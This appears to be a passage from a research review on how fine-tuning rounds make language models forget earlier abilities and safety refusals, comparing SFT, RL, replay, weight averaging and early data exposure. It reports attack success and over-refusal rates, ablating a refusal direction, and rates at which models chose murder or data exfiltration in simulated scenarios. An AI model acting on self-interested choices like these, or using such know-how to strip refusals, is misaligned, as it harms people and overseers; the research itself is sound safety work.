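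How much the language model forgot depended more on where the training answers came from than on whether training also penalised wrong ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded the model's own correct chemistry answers and ignored its mistakes, it forgot roughly as little as it did with full RL. This amounts to SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the current model. When they used a method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from elsewhere, the model forgot roughly as much as it did with ordinary SFT.

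### How fresh the model's own data must be

Chen and colleagues reached similar conclusions with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each on instruction following, on MMLU, or on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average loss across the other tasks, a math test and two safety tests. For SFT, a 70B Llama model wrote the answers, and a filter kept only the correct ones. The table shows the losses in percentage points for the two larger models, with negative values meaning improvement.

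| Model and new task | SFT, gain on the task | SFT, loss elsewhere | RL, gain on the task | RL, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

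Some of the SFT losses may be changes in the format of the model's answers. Llama 8B's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on the Countdown puzzle, probably because the model had begun to answer every request as if it were a puzzle, not because it had lost all its conversational ability.

Chen and colleagues attribute RL's low forgetting mainly to on-policy data. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference to RL, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm also forgot little, although they learned less.

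SFT on a model's own answers helped limit forgetting only if the answers were updated during training. Models trained on their own correct answers, sampled once before training, still forgot a lot. After training on MMLU this way, Llama 1B lost 35 points on other tasks, compared with 29 when it trained on the larger model's answers. Two Qwen models trained on new answers sampled before each pass over the data matched or exceeded the task accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. This approximates on-policy training and takes less compute than sampling at every update. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

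The model's own initial answers did surprisingly badly, given that a filtered sample of them should come from exactly the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues proved to be closest. This may be because Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt. Repeated training on a few samples can make those answers far too probable, whereas new samples reflect the model's current behaviour.

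### Where KL misleads

Chen and colleagues also tested whether KL predicts forgetting. RL always had the smallest KL and the smallest losses, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across all the runs in this comparison was only 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. This is a hard test because it pools tasks with very different KL values, which were often in the hundreds on Countdown and below 50 on MMLU.

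The comparison within each task avoids that problem, and KL predicted forgetting poorly there too. This comparison is between SFT on the larger model's answers and SFT on the model's own initial answers, for two models and three tasks. In four of the six cases, the version with the larger KL forgot less. KL separated RL from SFT well but did not help choose between two SFT datasets.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests why some changes in the responses do more harm than others. It analyses a simple linear classifier that can express each of two answers in several wordings. Suppose two wordings of "yes" score 2 each on an old prompt and two wordings of "no" score 1 each, so the model answers "yes". Training on a new dataset whose author strongly prefers one wording of "no" could shift the "no" scores to 2.5 and −0.5. Their average is still 1, but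 one wording of "no" now scores highest, so the model gets the old prompt wrong.

Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors even if every training answer is correct, though the errors disappear with long enough training. RL in the same setting causes none. The errors occur only if the preference for a wording is stronger for one answer than for the other and the new prompts are off-centre in the model's internal space. When the prompts were centred, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared in simulations with nearly unlimited data, although SFT would still have learned the author's wording and so raised the KL. These results are for a one-token linear model, so they describe a possible mechanism for language models but are not evidence that it operates in them.

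### Telling the two explanations apart

For a small weight change $\Delta$, the explanations are closely related. The loss of the old behaviour is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F_{\text{old}}\Delta$ and the KL on the new task is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F_{\text{new}}\Delta$, where $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ are the Fisher matrices measured on old and new prompts. KL on the new task should therefore predict forgetting well only if the model's outputs on the two tasks are sensitive to the same directions in the weights.

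KL measured on coding prompts might not predict damage to refusals. A coding round could barely change how the model writes code but still change how it responds to someone who asks for help making a weapon. KL on coding prompts wouldn't reflect that change, though it would be a large loss under the curvature explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't include refusals in their six tests. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests but averaged them with the others, so their main results don't show whether KL predicts damage to refusals either.

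If curvature determines the damage, two rounds that move the weights equally far in the directions that matter for the old task should do about equal damage, whoever wrote the responses. But if KL on the new task determines it, the round that trains the model to copy another author should do more.

In the image network, KL did clearly better than the Fisher-weighted change, at 96% against 58%. But the learning rates in the training runs differed by a factor of more than 300, and some of the weight changes were probably too large for the Fisher formula, which is accurate only for small changes. The result is therefore good evidence against using the formula for long or aggressive rounds, but weak evidence about whether it works for short, gentle ones.

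A similar test would involve fine-tuning a language model on the same coding prompts, using its own solutions in some runs and another model's in others. The test would compare pairs of runs with equal Fisher-weighted change, and then pairs with equal KL. Measuring refusals separately from general ability would show whether one explanation works for both.

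## Mixing earlier data into later rounds

The reminder examples in dual-stage mixed fine-tuning were a simple case of replay. In general, a developer saves prompts and responses from round A in a buffer, shuffles them into the data for round B, and trains on everything with the ordinary SFT loss. The round then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{buffer}}(\theta)$$

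where $\rho$ is the buffer's share of the training data. With 5,000 new examples and 50 stored ones, $\rho$ is about 1%. While the model still gives the stored responses with high probability, the second term is small and barely affects training. If round B starts to damage the old behaviour, that term grows and its gradient pushes back.

Methods differ in what they store, how much of it they use, and which loss they apply to it. A third party without the original data has to store a substitute, most obviously similar public data.

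### Stored refusals or the old model's scores

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added such a substitute to their sequences of code, German summaries and science questions. Their buffer held 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless but attack-like prompts with helpful answers, all from the public dataset WildJailbreak. They kept only prompts that the starting model already handled properly. Every round used the full buffer alongside 5,000 task examples, so the buffer made up 9% of the data.

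They wanted to separate two ways of using a buffer, and their loss has a term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r)$$

The task prompts and responses are $X$ and $Y$, and the stored ones are $X_r$ and $Y_r$. The function $f_\theta$ gives the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, and $Z_r$ contains the starting model's logits on the stored text. CE is cross-entropy, and MSE is the mean squared difference. Setting $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ trains the model on the stored responses. Setting $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ trains it to reproduce the starting model's logits, which is called logit distillation.

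Distillation and cross-entropy training can lead to different refusal rates. Suppose, as an invented example, that only two tokens can open a response, and the starting model gives a logit of 3 to the one that begins a refusal and 1 to the one that begins an answer. It then refuses 88% of the time. If these logits stay the same, the distillation loss and its gradient are both zero. The cross-entropy of the refusal is still 0.13, and training can reduce it by pushing the refusal probability towards 100%.

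The table gives averages over three orders of the task rounds. The over-refusal rates come from 500 harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Training | Mistral, ASR | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, ASR | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task rounds | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Task data only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With stored responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
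| With logit distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

After training on stored responses, Mistral complied with almost no harmful requests, but it refused two thirds of the harmless ones. Distillation kept both models close to their starting behaviour, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones.

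Retention can't explain Mistral's fall from 52% to 1%, because the model had never been that safe before. The stored refusals amounted to new safety training, spread over three task rounds. They also had more influence than their 9% share suggests, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the task loss and the buffer loss separately within each batch. A single stored example could therefore count as much as all the task examples in the same batch. A smaller $\beta$ might have reduced over-refusal, but they did not vary it.

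Combining the two losses helped more with ordinary harmless requests than the table suggests. On XSTest, a set of 250 milder prompts, the over-refusal rate started at 4.8% in both models. It rose to 28.0% on Mistral and 24.9% on Llama with stored responses alone, but only to 17.3% and 10.5% with both losses. The combined reduction in ASR is smaller than the sum of the separate reductions, largely because distillation alone had already brought Llama's ASR down to 4.9%, leaving less than five points for the stored refusals to remove.

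Replay also removed most of the effect of order on safety. With both losses, the final ASR over all six orders ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama. Without replay, it had varied by 18 points on Mistral and 33 on Llama. Gemma stayed between 1.7% and 2.5%. Task scores were about the same as without replay. A developer who can include safety data in every round therefore needs to worry much less about the order of the task rounds, though over-refusal on Mistral still varied between 56% and 68%.

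The obvious way to reduce over-refusal is to add more harmless prompts to the buffer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in two of the Mistral orders, again with both losses. In one order, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% and the ASR rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. That is a reasonable trade-off, but the model still refused nearly four times as many harmless requests as it had before the task rounds.

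### A preserved refusal direction is not preserved safety

Testing a model on hundreds of prompts after every round is slow, so an internal measurement would be convenient. Earlier research linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Removing it makes many models stop refusing. If task training weakens refusals by rotating this direction, a developer could monitor how far it has turned.

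Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the cosine similarity between the direction before and after the three rounds, where 1 means that it has not turned. On Mistral, the similarity was 0.74 after task training alone and 0.72 after training with stored responses, so the direction had turned about equally far. However, the ASR was 70% after task training alone and 1% after training with stored responses. Distillation left the direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.98, but the ASR was 47%.

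They also removed each model's own direction. On Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals in the model trained by distillation but only 6% in the model trained on stored responses. The second model may refuse through another direction, or the relevant direction may be in a different layer, since they examined only one layer per model. Either way, the angle is a poor substitute for measuring ASR and over-refusal.

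### Whose answers to replay

A buffer normally stores the responses from the original dataset, which the model didn't write. Training on such responses seems to be one cause of forgetting, so the model's own answers might work better. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark. After each round, the current model answers prompts from all the earlier tasks once. A scoring rule ranks the answers, and the best go into the next round as ordinary SFT examples.

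With a buffer of 1% of the round's data, average backward transfer on Qwen2.5-7B was −2.3 points, compared with −4.3 for ordinary replay and −13.9 for no replay. On Llama-3.1-8B the figures were −2.9, −5.4 and −17.1.

The advantage of on-policy replay over ordinary replay is less certain than these numbers suggest. The paper gives Qwen2.5's overall accuracy as 65.5% with on-policy replay and 62.6% with ordinary replay, but the eight task scores in the same table average 66.1% and 65.5%. For Llama, averaging the task scores shrinks the gap from 3.6 points to 0.9. The results for a third model, Qwen3-8B, hardly count as independent confirmation. In one version of the method, it scores exactly 2.58 points above Qwen2.5 on all eight tasks, which two separately trained models would not produce.

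The method also replaces the stored answers with the model's own and selects prompts that the model answers well. Training on the dataset's answers to those same prompts would show which change matters. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replayed the model's worst answers instead of its best, with a 10% buffer, backward transfer was −3.5 points, worse than the −1.4 of ordinary replay. So using the model's own answers is not enough, and the answers also have to be good. The version that ranked answers by the model's confidence let through some confidently wrong ones, and accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems ended at 59.6%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary replay.

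De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a cleaner test of authorship, starting from a side effect of safety training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,963 responses that Claude Opus had written from a philosophical outlook centred on impermanence. This reduced how often the model chose murder in simulated scenarios that test for self-interested misbehaviour, from over 40% to about 5%. But its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond also fell, from 70% to 48%, partly because it often failed to give a final answer.

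They then mixed in 2,956 general instructions unrelated to the outlook. GPQA accuracy was 72% when Qwen itself had written the answers and 39% when Claude Sonnet had answered the same prompts. After training on Sonnet's answers, the model gave a recognisable answer to only about half of the GPQA questions. Sonnet is a strong model, so poor training answers are unlikely to explain the lower score. The comparison rests on one run of each kind, but the gap is very large.

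The model that rewrites the training data may only need to be similar to the one being trained, not the same. In a smaller experiment on a 4B Qwen model, de la Fuente and Conmy varied which model rewrote the data. Rewrites by a 27B Qwen model preserved GPQA accuracy about as well as the small model's own, at roughly 67%, while rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Sonnet left it between 57% and 60%. However, rewrites by a similar model may be less effective at teaching the intended traits, since the small model learned them less strongly from its own rewrites than from GPT-4.1's.

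Writing the replay data with the model itself avoids that conflict, because another author can still write the examples of the new behaviour.

### From the start or afterwards

A developer who notices lost ability only after a round might prefer to repair it with a further round of general data. De la Fuente and Conmy compared this with mixing the data in from the start, where the general examples made up 23% of the training set:

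| Training of Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | Murder rate in scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus responses only | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen's own general answers mixed in from the start | 69% | 5.4% |
| Qwen's own general answers added afterwards | 71% | 48% |

Both schedules restored the lost accuracy, but only the mixture kept the trained behaviour; the separate later round apparently erased it. One likely reason is that Qwen wrote the general answers before it learned the new outlook. Training on those answers alone moves the model back towards its earlier behaviour, whereas in a mixture the Opus responses counteract this throughout.

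The two runs do not match exactly. The one with the added round came from an earlier series of experiments and did not continue from a checkpoint of the other. Its murder rate is also listed as 35%, not 48%, in a table elsewhere in the paper, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The direction is fairly clear, because even 35% is more than six times the rate with the mixed data, and in a separate durability test, later training on harmless data also eroded the behaviour.

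A repair round is itself a later round, so it can damage any behaviour its data leave out. If the developer can only repair the model afterwards, it would make sense to include some examples of the new behaviour in the repair data too.

### How much is enough

Very small shares of earlier data can preserve a skill. Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, an instruction-tuned model with only 250 million parameters, to solve simple equations. He tested how well it could still judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

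| Share of sentence pairs in training | Equations solved | Sentence pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| 0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 6.2% | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 12.5% | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 25% | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 86.2% |

A 6% share prevented the collapse and raised the score above its original level. Guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time, so the model that scored 16.5% had probably stopped giving valid labels. Replay may therefore have done more to preserve the answer format than the model's understanding of sentences, and preserving a format should take much less data. Although 6% is a small share, it meant about 26,000 sentence pairs per pass, because the training set had 392,702 equations. Reynolds ran each mixture only once. The model also solved only 12% of the equations, which makes the experiment a weak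 test of whether mixing harms the new skill.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of earlier data replayed when training Qwen2.5-7B. Plain sequential training gave a backward transfer of −13.9 points, while ordinary replay of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% gave −4.3, −3.9, −3.5 and −1.4. Most of the benefit came from the first 1%, or about 50 examples from each earlier task. Dong and colleagues similarly found that a few hundred examples recovered much of the loss in math.

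Refusals seem to need somewhat more mixed-in data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions and added randomly chosen safety examples from a public dataset. On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate was about 58% with no safety examples, 51% with 50, 27% with 150, 9% with 500 and 7% with 1,000. The benefit levelled off at around 500 examples, or 2.5% of the data, while refusals of harmless requests kept increasing. The base version of Llama 2 has no safety training to forget, so this experiment mostly measures how many examples it takes to teach refusal during a round of general fine-tuning.

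### Replay can help the new task too

Replay can weaken or improve performance on the new task, though the usual assumption is that it protects old abilities and weakens the new one. When Dong and colleagues kept a quarter of the code and math data in a general round, the conversation grade fell. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found cases where general data improved the new task.

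Researchers pretrained models with 150 million parameters on general web text, then trained them on 4 million tokens of one kind of target data. In some runs they used replay, mixing fresh web text into the second stage and shortening the first to keep total training the same. They measured data efficiency as how many times more target data a model would need to reach the same loss on that kind of data without replay. With the best share of web text, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for math and 1.09 for code.

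Two tests on 8B Llama models came closer to normal practice. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to operate websites from a limited number of demonstrations. Mixing in general instructions raised its accuracy from 32.9% by up to 4.5 points and helped more than mixing in demonstrations from another web task. In the second, the base model trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, and mixing in general text raised its accuracy on Basque questions by up to two points.

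Kotha and Liang offer two explanations for the effect of replay, neither of which has been established. One is that the initial updates on new data can be unstable, and replay slightly reduces this instability. The other is that a model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can fit its accidental features, which general data may discourage.

When three quarters of the target data had already appeared in pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Replay is therefore most likely to help with a small dataset on a subject that was rare in the model's pretraining data. Ordinary code and math rounds on a recent model are not a close match for that case, and the small models were evaluated by loss on raw text, not by the quality of their answers. If pretraining is already finished, replay also adds training, and a 20% replay share means a quarter more updates for the same amount of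 new data.

### Which safety examples to keep

Too many safety examples cause over-refusal, so developers have reason to choose them carefully. Pham and colleagues sorted theirs into four kinds: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. The third kind includes a request to look up the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, for which the "safe" response is a lecture about robbery. In trials with 50 examples of a single kind, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most.

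They then combined this filter with balance across types of harm, so that no single subject dominated the sample:

| Safety examples added | ASR, random choice | ASR, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |

At 150 examples, the careful choice lowered the ASR by 7 points. Interpolating in the random column, about 50 more random examples would do the same. Selection is therefore worth having when safety data are scarce or when every extra refusal carries a cost, but quantity matters more. The method also reduced harmfulness in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which do have refusals to lose. (The abstract describes its smallest effective addition as 0.05% of the data, but 100 examples in 20,000 are 0.5%.)

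Pham and colleagues ranked the four kinds by harmfulness and general helpfulness, but not by over-refusal. Mistral's over-refusal fell substantially when half of the buffer consisted of harmless prompts with helpful answers, so a buffer of only refusals may be a bad choice overall, even if it is the most efficient way to lower the ASR.

### What open developers do

Documented recipes for open models mostly avoid the problem by putting every kind of data in the same round. According to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), the Tülu 3 mixture covers math, code, reasoning, general conversation, languages other than English, precise instructions and safety.

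*Tulu 3* (2024) tested its data mixture by removing one part at a time. Without the safety data, most skills stayed about the same and only the safety average dropped, so the paper describes that data as largely orthogonal to the rest. Removing the math data lowered both math scores. Removing a group of synthetic examples written for particular skills lowered code, math and instruction-following scores. Average performance kept improving as the mixture grew, although truthfulness declined.

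This is evidence that a model can train on safety data without losing math or coding ability when all the data is in one mixture. It doesn't extend to safety training in a separate round, where no math examples counteract the damage and Huang and colleagues saw reasoning scores fall sharply.

The OLMo 3 developers used both approaches. They tested how to combine datasets, starting from a base of 100,000 examples, and *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes a deliberate sequence of rounds. The developers began SFT for Instruct, the ordinary assistant, from the model that had already been through SFT for long reasoning, and they removed the reasoning traces from any examples they reused. They found that this starting point significantly improved the assistant.

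In the stage-by-stage results of Latif and colleagues, the assistant had a lower ASR after SFT than the reasoning model did. If those are the models the recipe describes, the assistant's lower ASR comes from a second SFT round on top of the first. That later round would have made the model safer, presumably because its broad mixture included examples of refusal. But the round also taught the model to answer without thinking at length, which may explain part of the difference.

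### Averaging weights instead of storing data

A third party with no earlier data at all still has the earlier weights. Averaging them with the new ones at the end of a round was unreliable when Harmon and colleagues tried it. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, average during the round instead. At regular intervals they replace the current weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_A + (1-\beta)\,\theta$$

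where $\theta_A$ are the weights from the end of the previous round, and then continue training on the new data. With $\beta = 0.5$, each average halves the distance from $\theta_A$, and the training that follows can recover what the model lost on the new task.

The method resembles a penalty on the squared distance from $\theta_A$. With penalty strength $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$, one update under such a penalty is

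$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta + \eta\lambda\,\theta_A - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$$

which is also a weighted average with $\theta_A$, combined with a step on the new task. Unlike Cohere's penalty for Command A, this one pulls towards a model that has already learned the earlier task. Averaging only a few times per round also avoids keeping both sets of weights in memory at every update.

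Kleiman and colleagues trained three models on math and then on legal questions. The table gives GSM8K scores:

| Model | After math | After law, no protection | Averaged once at the end | Averaged four times | 10% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42% | 0% | 0.2% | 46% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60% | 0% | 1% | 35% | 51% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 38% | 0% | 5% | 31% | 33% |

Averaging four times preserved far more math performance than averaging once, and in two of the three models it came close to matching replay. The scores of zero after the law round exaggerate how much math ability the models lost. The original models also scored zero before any math training, so the test evidently requires an answer format that they did not produce, and training on short legal classifications could easily make the models stop using it.

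The effect on the new task varied by model. For Qwen, the average over three legal tests was 87% with four averages, against 88% without protection. For Pythia it fell from 77% to 68%, and for Llama from 81% to 54%, though replay did no better on Llama. Results were worse when the new task was code. When Pythia was trained on code after math, four averages kept its math score at 35%, but did so by keeping the model from learning to code. It solved only 3.8% of HumanEval problems, down from 7.4% before any fine-tuning.

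Weight distances from the Pythia runs on math and law suggest why replay often works better than averaging. Without protection, the law round moved the weights 91 units from the math model. Four averages limited this to 24 units. With replay, the weights moved 82 units, yet the model kept most of its math ability. Replay lets the weights move far in directions that don't matter for the old task, while averaging restrains movement in every direction.

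None of these tests involved refusals, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a related method on refusals. The method, SafeLoRA, also works on the weights and needs no stored examples. It filters the later LoRA updates using the difference between a model's weights before and after its original instruction and safety tuning. On Llama, it lowered the average ASR after the task rounds from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the same setting left the ASR slightly higher than plain fine-tuning did. The strictest setting, tested in one task order, brought Mistral's ASR back only to about its starting level of 52%.

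## Training a behaviour so that it survives later rounds

Replay and weight averaging help only if whoever runs the later round uses them. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't count on that, but does control how the model first learns a behaviour. Some training methods may make the behaviour last longer than others do.

### Showing the model the data early

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small models from scratch in three stages. They pretrained each model on general web text, post-trained it on a much smaller dataset to teach it a target subject, and then ran plain SFT on another subject, as a third party might do with a downloaded model. The subjects were music, chemistry and general instructions, in four pairings such as music followed by chemistry. Most models had 135 million parameters and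 were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens, while the larger ones had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on 20 billion.

Early exposure means mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining, then running post-training as usual. The models went through that data at most once during pretraining. The music dataset had up to 300 million tokens, so it made up no more than about 3% of the 135M model's pretraining text.

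In one comparison, post-training on music continued until the loss on held-out music text stopped falling. At that point, models that had seen music in pretraining had nearly the same loss as models that had not. After a further round of training on chemistry, music loss was lower in models that had seen more music in pretraining. A developer who compared these models before release would have had no reason to prefer one, even though some would later forget much less than others.

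Two models can have the same loss and rely on different weights to reach it. Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each learned feature is the product of a weight in one layer and a weight in the other. For a single feature with weights $a$ and $b$ and an ideal strength of $\beta$, the loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = (ab-\beta)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = 2(ab-\beta)\,b$$

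If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both slopes are zero and training can't start building the feature. If both are 0.1 and $\beta$ is 1, each slope is about −0.2, so training increases both weights, which grow faster as they get larger.

Suppose some features are useful only for music. Pretraining on web text alone leaves them at zero, so the music round has to lower its loss by changing features that also matter for general text and chemistry. The chemistry round then changes those features again, and the model forgets what it learned about music. With early exposure, the music-only features have already begun to grow, and the music round can strengthen them. The chemistry data don't activate them, so their gradient in the last round is zero and they survive.

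Pretraining can learn features from a small share of music data if the features are strong. When music makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, a feature of strength $\beta$ has an effective strength of $\alpha\beta$, and pretraining learns the feature only if $\alpha\beta$ exceeds a threshold. At a 3% share, $\beta$ must be more than about 33 times the threshold.

The explanation assumes that the music-only features are exactly zero after ordinary pretraining and that the later data never uses them. Real networks start from small random weights, so a long music round could probably build some of these features by itself. A later round on a similar subject would also change them, even after early exposure.

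### Splitting a fixed amount of data

Early exposure gave the models extra passes over the music data, and those passes, rather than the timing, might have caused the better retention. So Feng and colleagues ran another experiment in which every model saw each music token exactly once, either in pretraining or in post-training.

Moving data into pretraining raised the music loss right after post-training but lowered it after the chemistry round. Concentrated training at the end fits the model more closely to the subject, while early exposure makes what it has learned harder to overwrite. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, which seems right for a developer who wants good performance both at release and after someone else's fine-tuning. For retention alone, their results support putting most or all of the data into pretraining, since the loss after the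 chemistry round fell consistently as the pretraining share grew.

Both experiments used one learning rate for the last round. To check that the benefit didn't depend on such choices, the researchers trained models with many settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the old subject and on the new one. Early exposure improved the trade-off in all four pairings at 135M parameters. At 1B parameters, it improved the trade-off when the model had learned music, but not noticeably when it had learned general instructions from the FLAN dataset.

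It helped again at 1B with the Tülu 3 mixture, which includes math, code and safety examples. This is the study's closest test of safety, but it measured loss on held-out text from the whole mixture, so the model could have kept most of its ability to predict that text while losing many of its refusals.

### Replay and dropout during the first lesson

Feng and colleagues also tried two changes to post-training itself. One was replay, which here meant making general web text 1% of the post-training data. The other was dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each update so that the model can't depend too heavily on a few units.

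At 135M parameters, replay and dropout both improved retention after the last round, with or without early exposure. At 1B, dropout still helped, but replay alone made little difference, even at 10%. Combining early exposure, replay and dropout gave the best trade-off at 1B, though dropout often made the model worse at predicting general web text. Kotha and Liang had found that replay stops helping once a model has seen much of the target data in pretraining. That can't fully explain the weak result at 1B, because replay did little even without early exposure.

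Models that learned the target subject through full fine-tuning generally had a better trade-off than models that learned it through LoRA. Using LoRA in a later round tends to protect earlier behaviour, but using it to teach a behaviour may make that behaviour easier to lose.

Repeating the fine-tuning data many times during pretraining seems to help even before a third round of training. In experiments on 1B models with 200 billion tokens of pretraining, researchers repeated a dataset of about 300 million tokens up to 33 times during pretraining and then fine-tuned on it. After fine-tuning, loss on the target subject was 2.0% lower for music and 0.8% lower for chemistry than without the early data, and the models forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found almost no such immediate gain, perhaps because their models saw the data only once in pretraining. The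 experiments with repeated data had no third round, so they did not test whether more repetition would also make the new knowledge last longer.

### Familiar examples in a released model

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining to test this on a large model. Feng and colleagues instead looked for the same pattern in OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released both the base model and the version after SFT. They fine-tuned the SFT version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 examples from its earlier SFT data.

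The loss rose least on examples that the base model already predicted well. Among examples on which the SFT model had the same loss, those familiar to the base model were still forgotten only about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones, so the difference isn't explained just by how well the SFT model predicted them. This fits the results on early exposure, although familiar examples may differ in other ways, such as how specialised their content is.

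If familiarity protects a behaviour, the usual way of teaching refusals may be a poor one. For *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected two chat models' responses to 1,000 harmful requests. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses began with "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening in answers to harmless requests appeared in about 1% of them. The researchers suspected that such stock phrases are easy to learn and to lose because they have little to do with the request or with how the model otherwise writes.

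In a comparison of responses to the same four harmful requests, a fixed refusal produced a gradient of size 59 in the model's output layer, and an unrelated fixed sentence produced one of 54. Responses that discussed the particular request produced a gradient of only 7, because the model already assigned them fairly high probability. The responses also differed in length, which may account for part of the gap.

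They then gave base models safety training with one kind of response or the other, followed by a round of harmless fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a response graded 3 or higher on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

| Safety data | Fixed refusals, before and after | Responses specific to the request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | 49%, 75% | 29%, 59% |
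| SORRY-Bench | 24%, 87% | 11%, 70% |
| BeaverTails | 42%, 80% | 35%, 61% |

Training on specific responses gave a safer model both before and after the later round, but whether that safety lasted better depends on the measure. On Do-Not-Answer, the share of harmful responses rose by 30 percentage points with specific responses and by 26 with fixed refusals, so safety lasted slightly less well with specific responses by that measure. But models trained on specific responses kept a larger share of their original safe responses on all three datasets. On SORRY-Bench, they kept 33%, compared with 18% for fixed refusals. By either measure, most of these models lost a great deal of safety after one round of training on harmless data, and using specific responses did not come close to preventing the loss.

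### Trained values under harmless fine-tuning

De la Fuente and Conmy ran their durability test on two public versions of Qwen3-32B, both trained in the impermanence outlook. One was trained only with SFT on responses written from that outlook. Before SFT, the other was also trained on synthetic documents about the outlook, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called midtraining.

They gave both versions the same further SFT on general instructions that Qwen itself had answered. As before, they measured how often the model chose murder in simulated scenarios, and averaged this with how often it chose exfiltration (smuggling out data). The original Qwen model averaged 40% to 46%, and training in the outlook had lowered this substantially.

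At the worst point of the harmless round, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of that improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. For a model whose rate had dropped from 42% to 10%, these losses would raise it to about 38% and 22%, respectively. Both models' GPQA scores went up because the round repaired damage from the alignment training, so someone who tracked only ability would have judged the round a success.

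Each version went through the round only once, but the gap is large enough that midtraining probably helped. The reason is less clear, because the midtrained model also received more total training on the outlook, which may have mattered as much as the documents or their timing. A fair comparison would give the SFT-only model an equal amount of extra SFT.

This harmless round was also a severe test of the outlook, because its general answers again came from a version of Qwen that had not yet learned it. A round of code written by another model might erode the outlook less, or in a different way.

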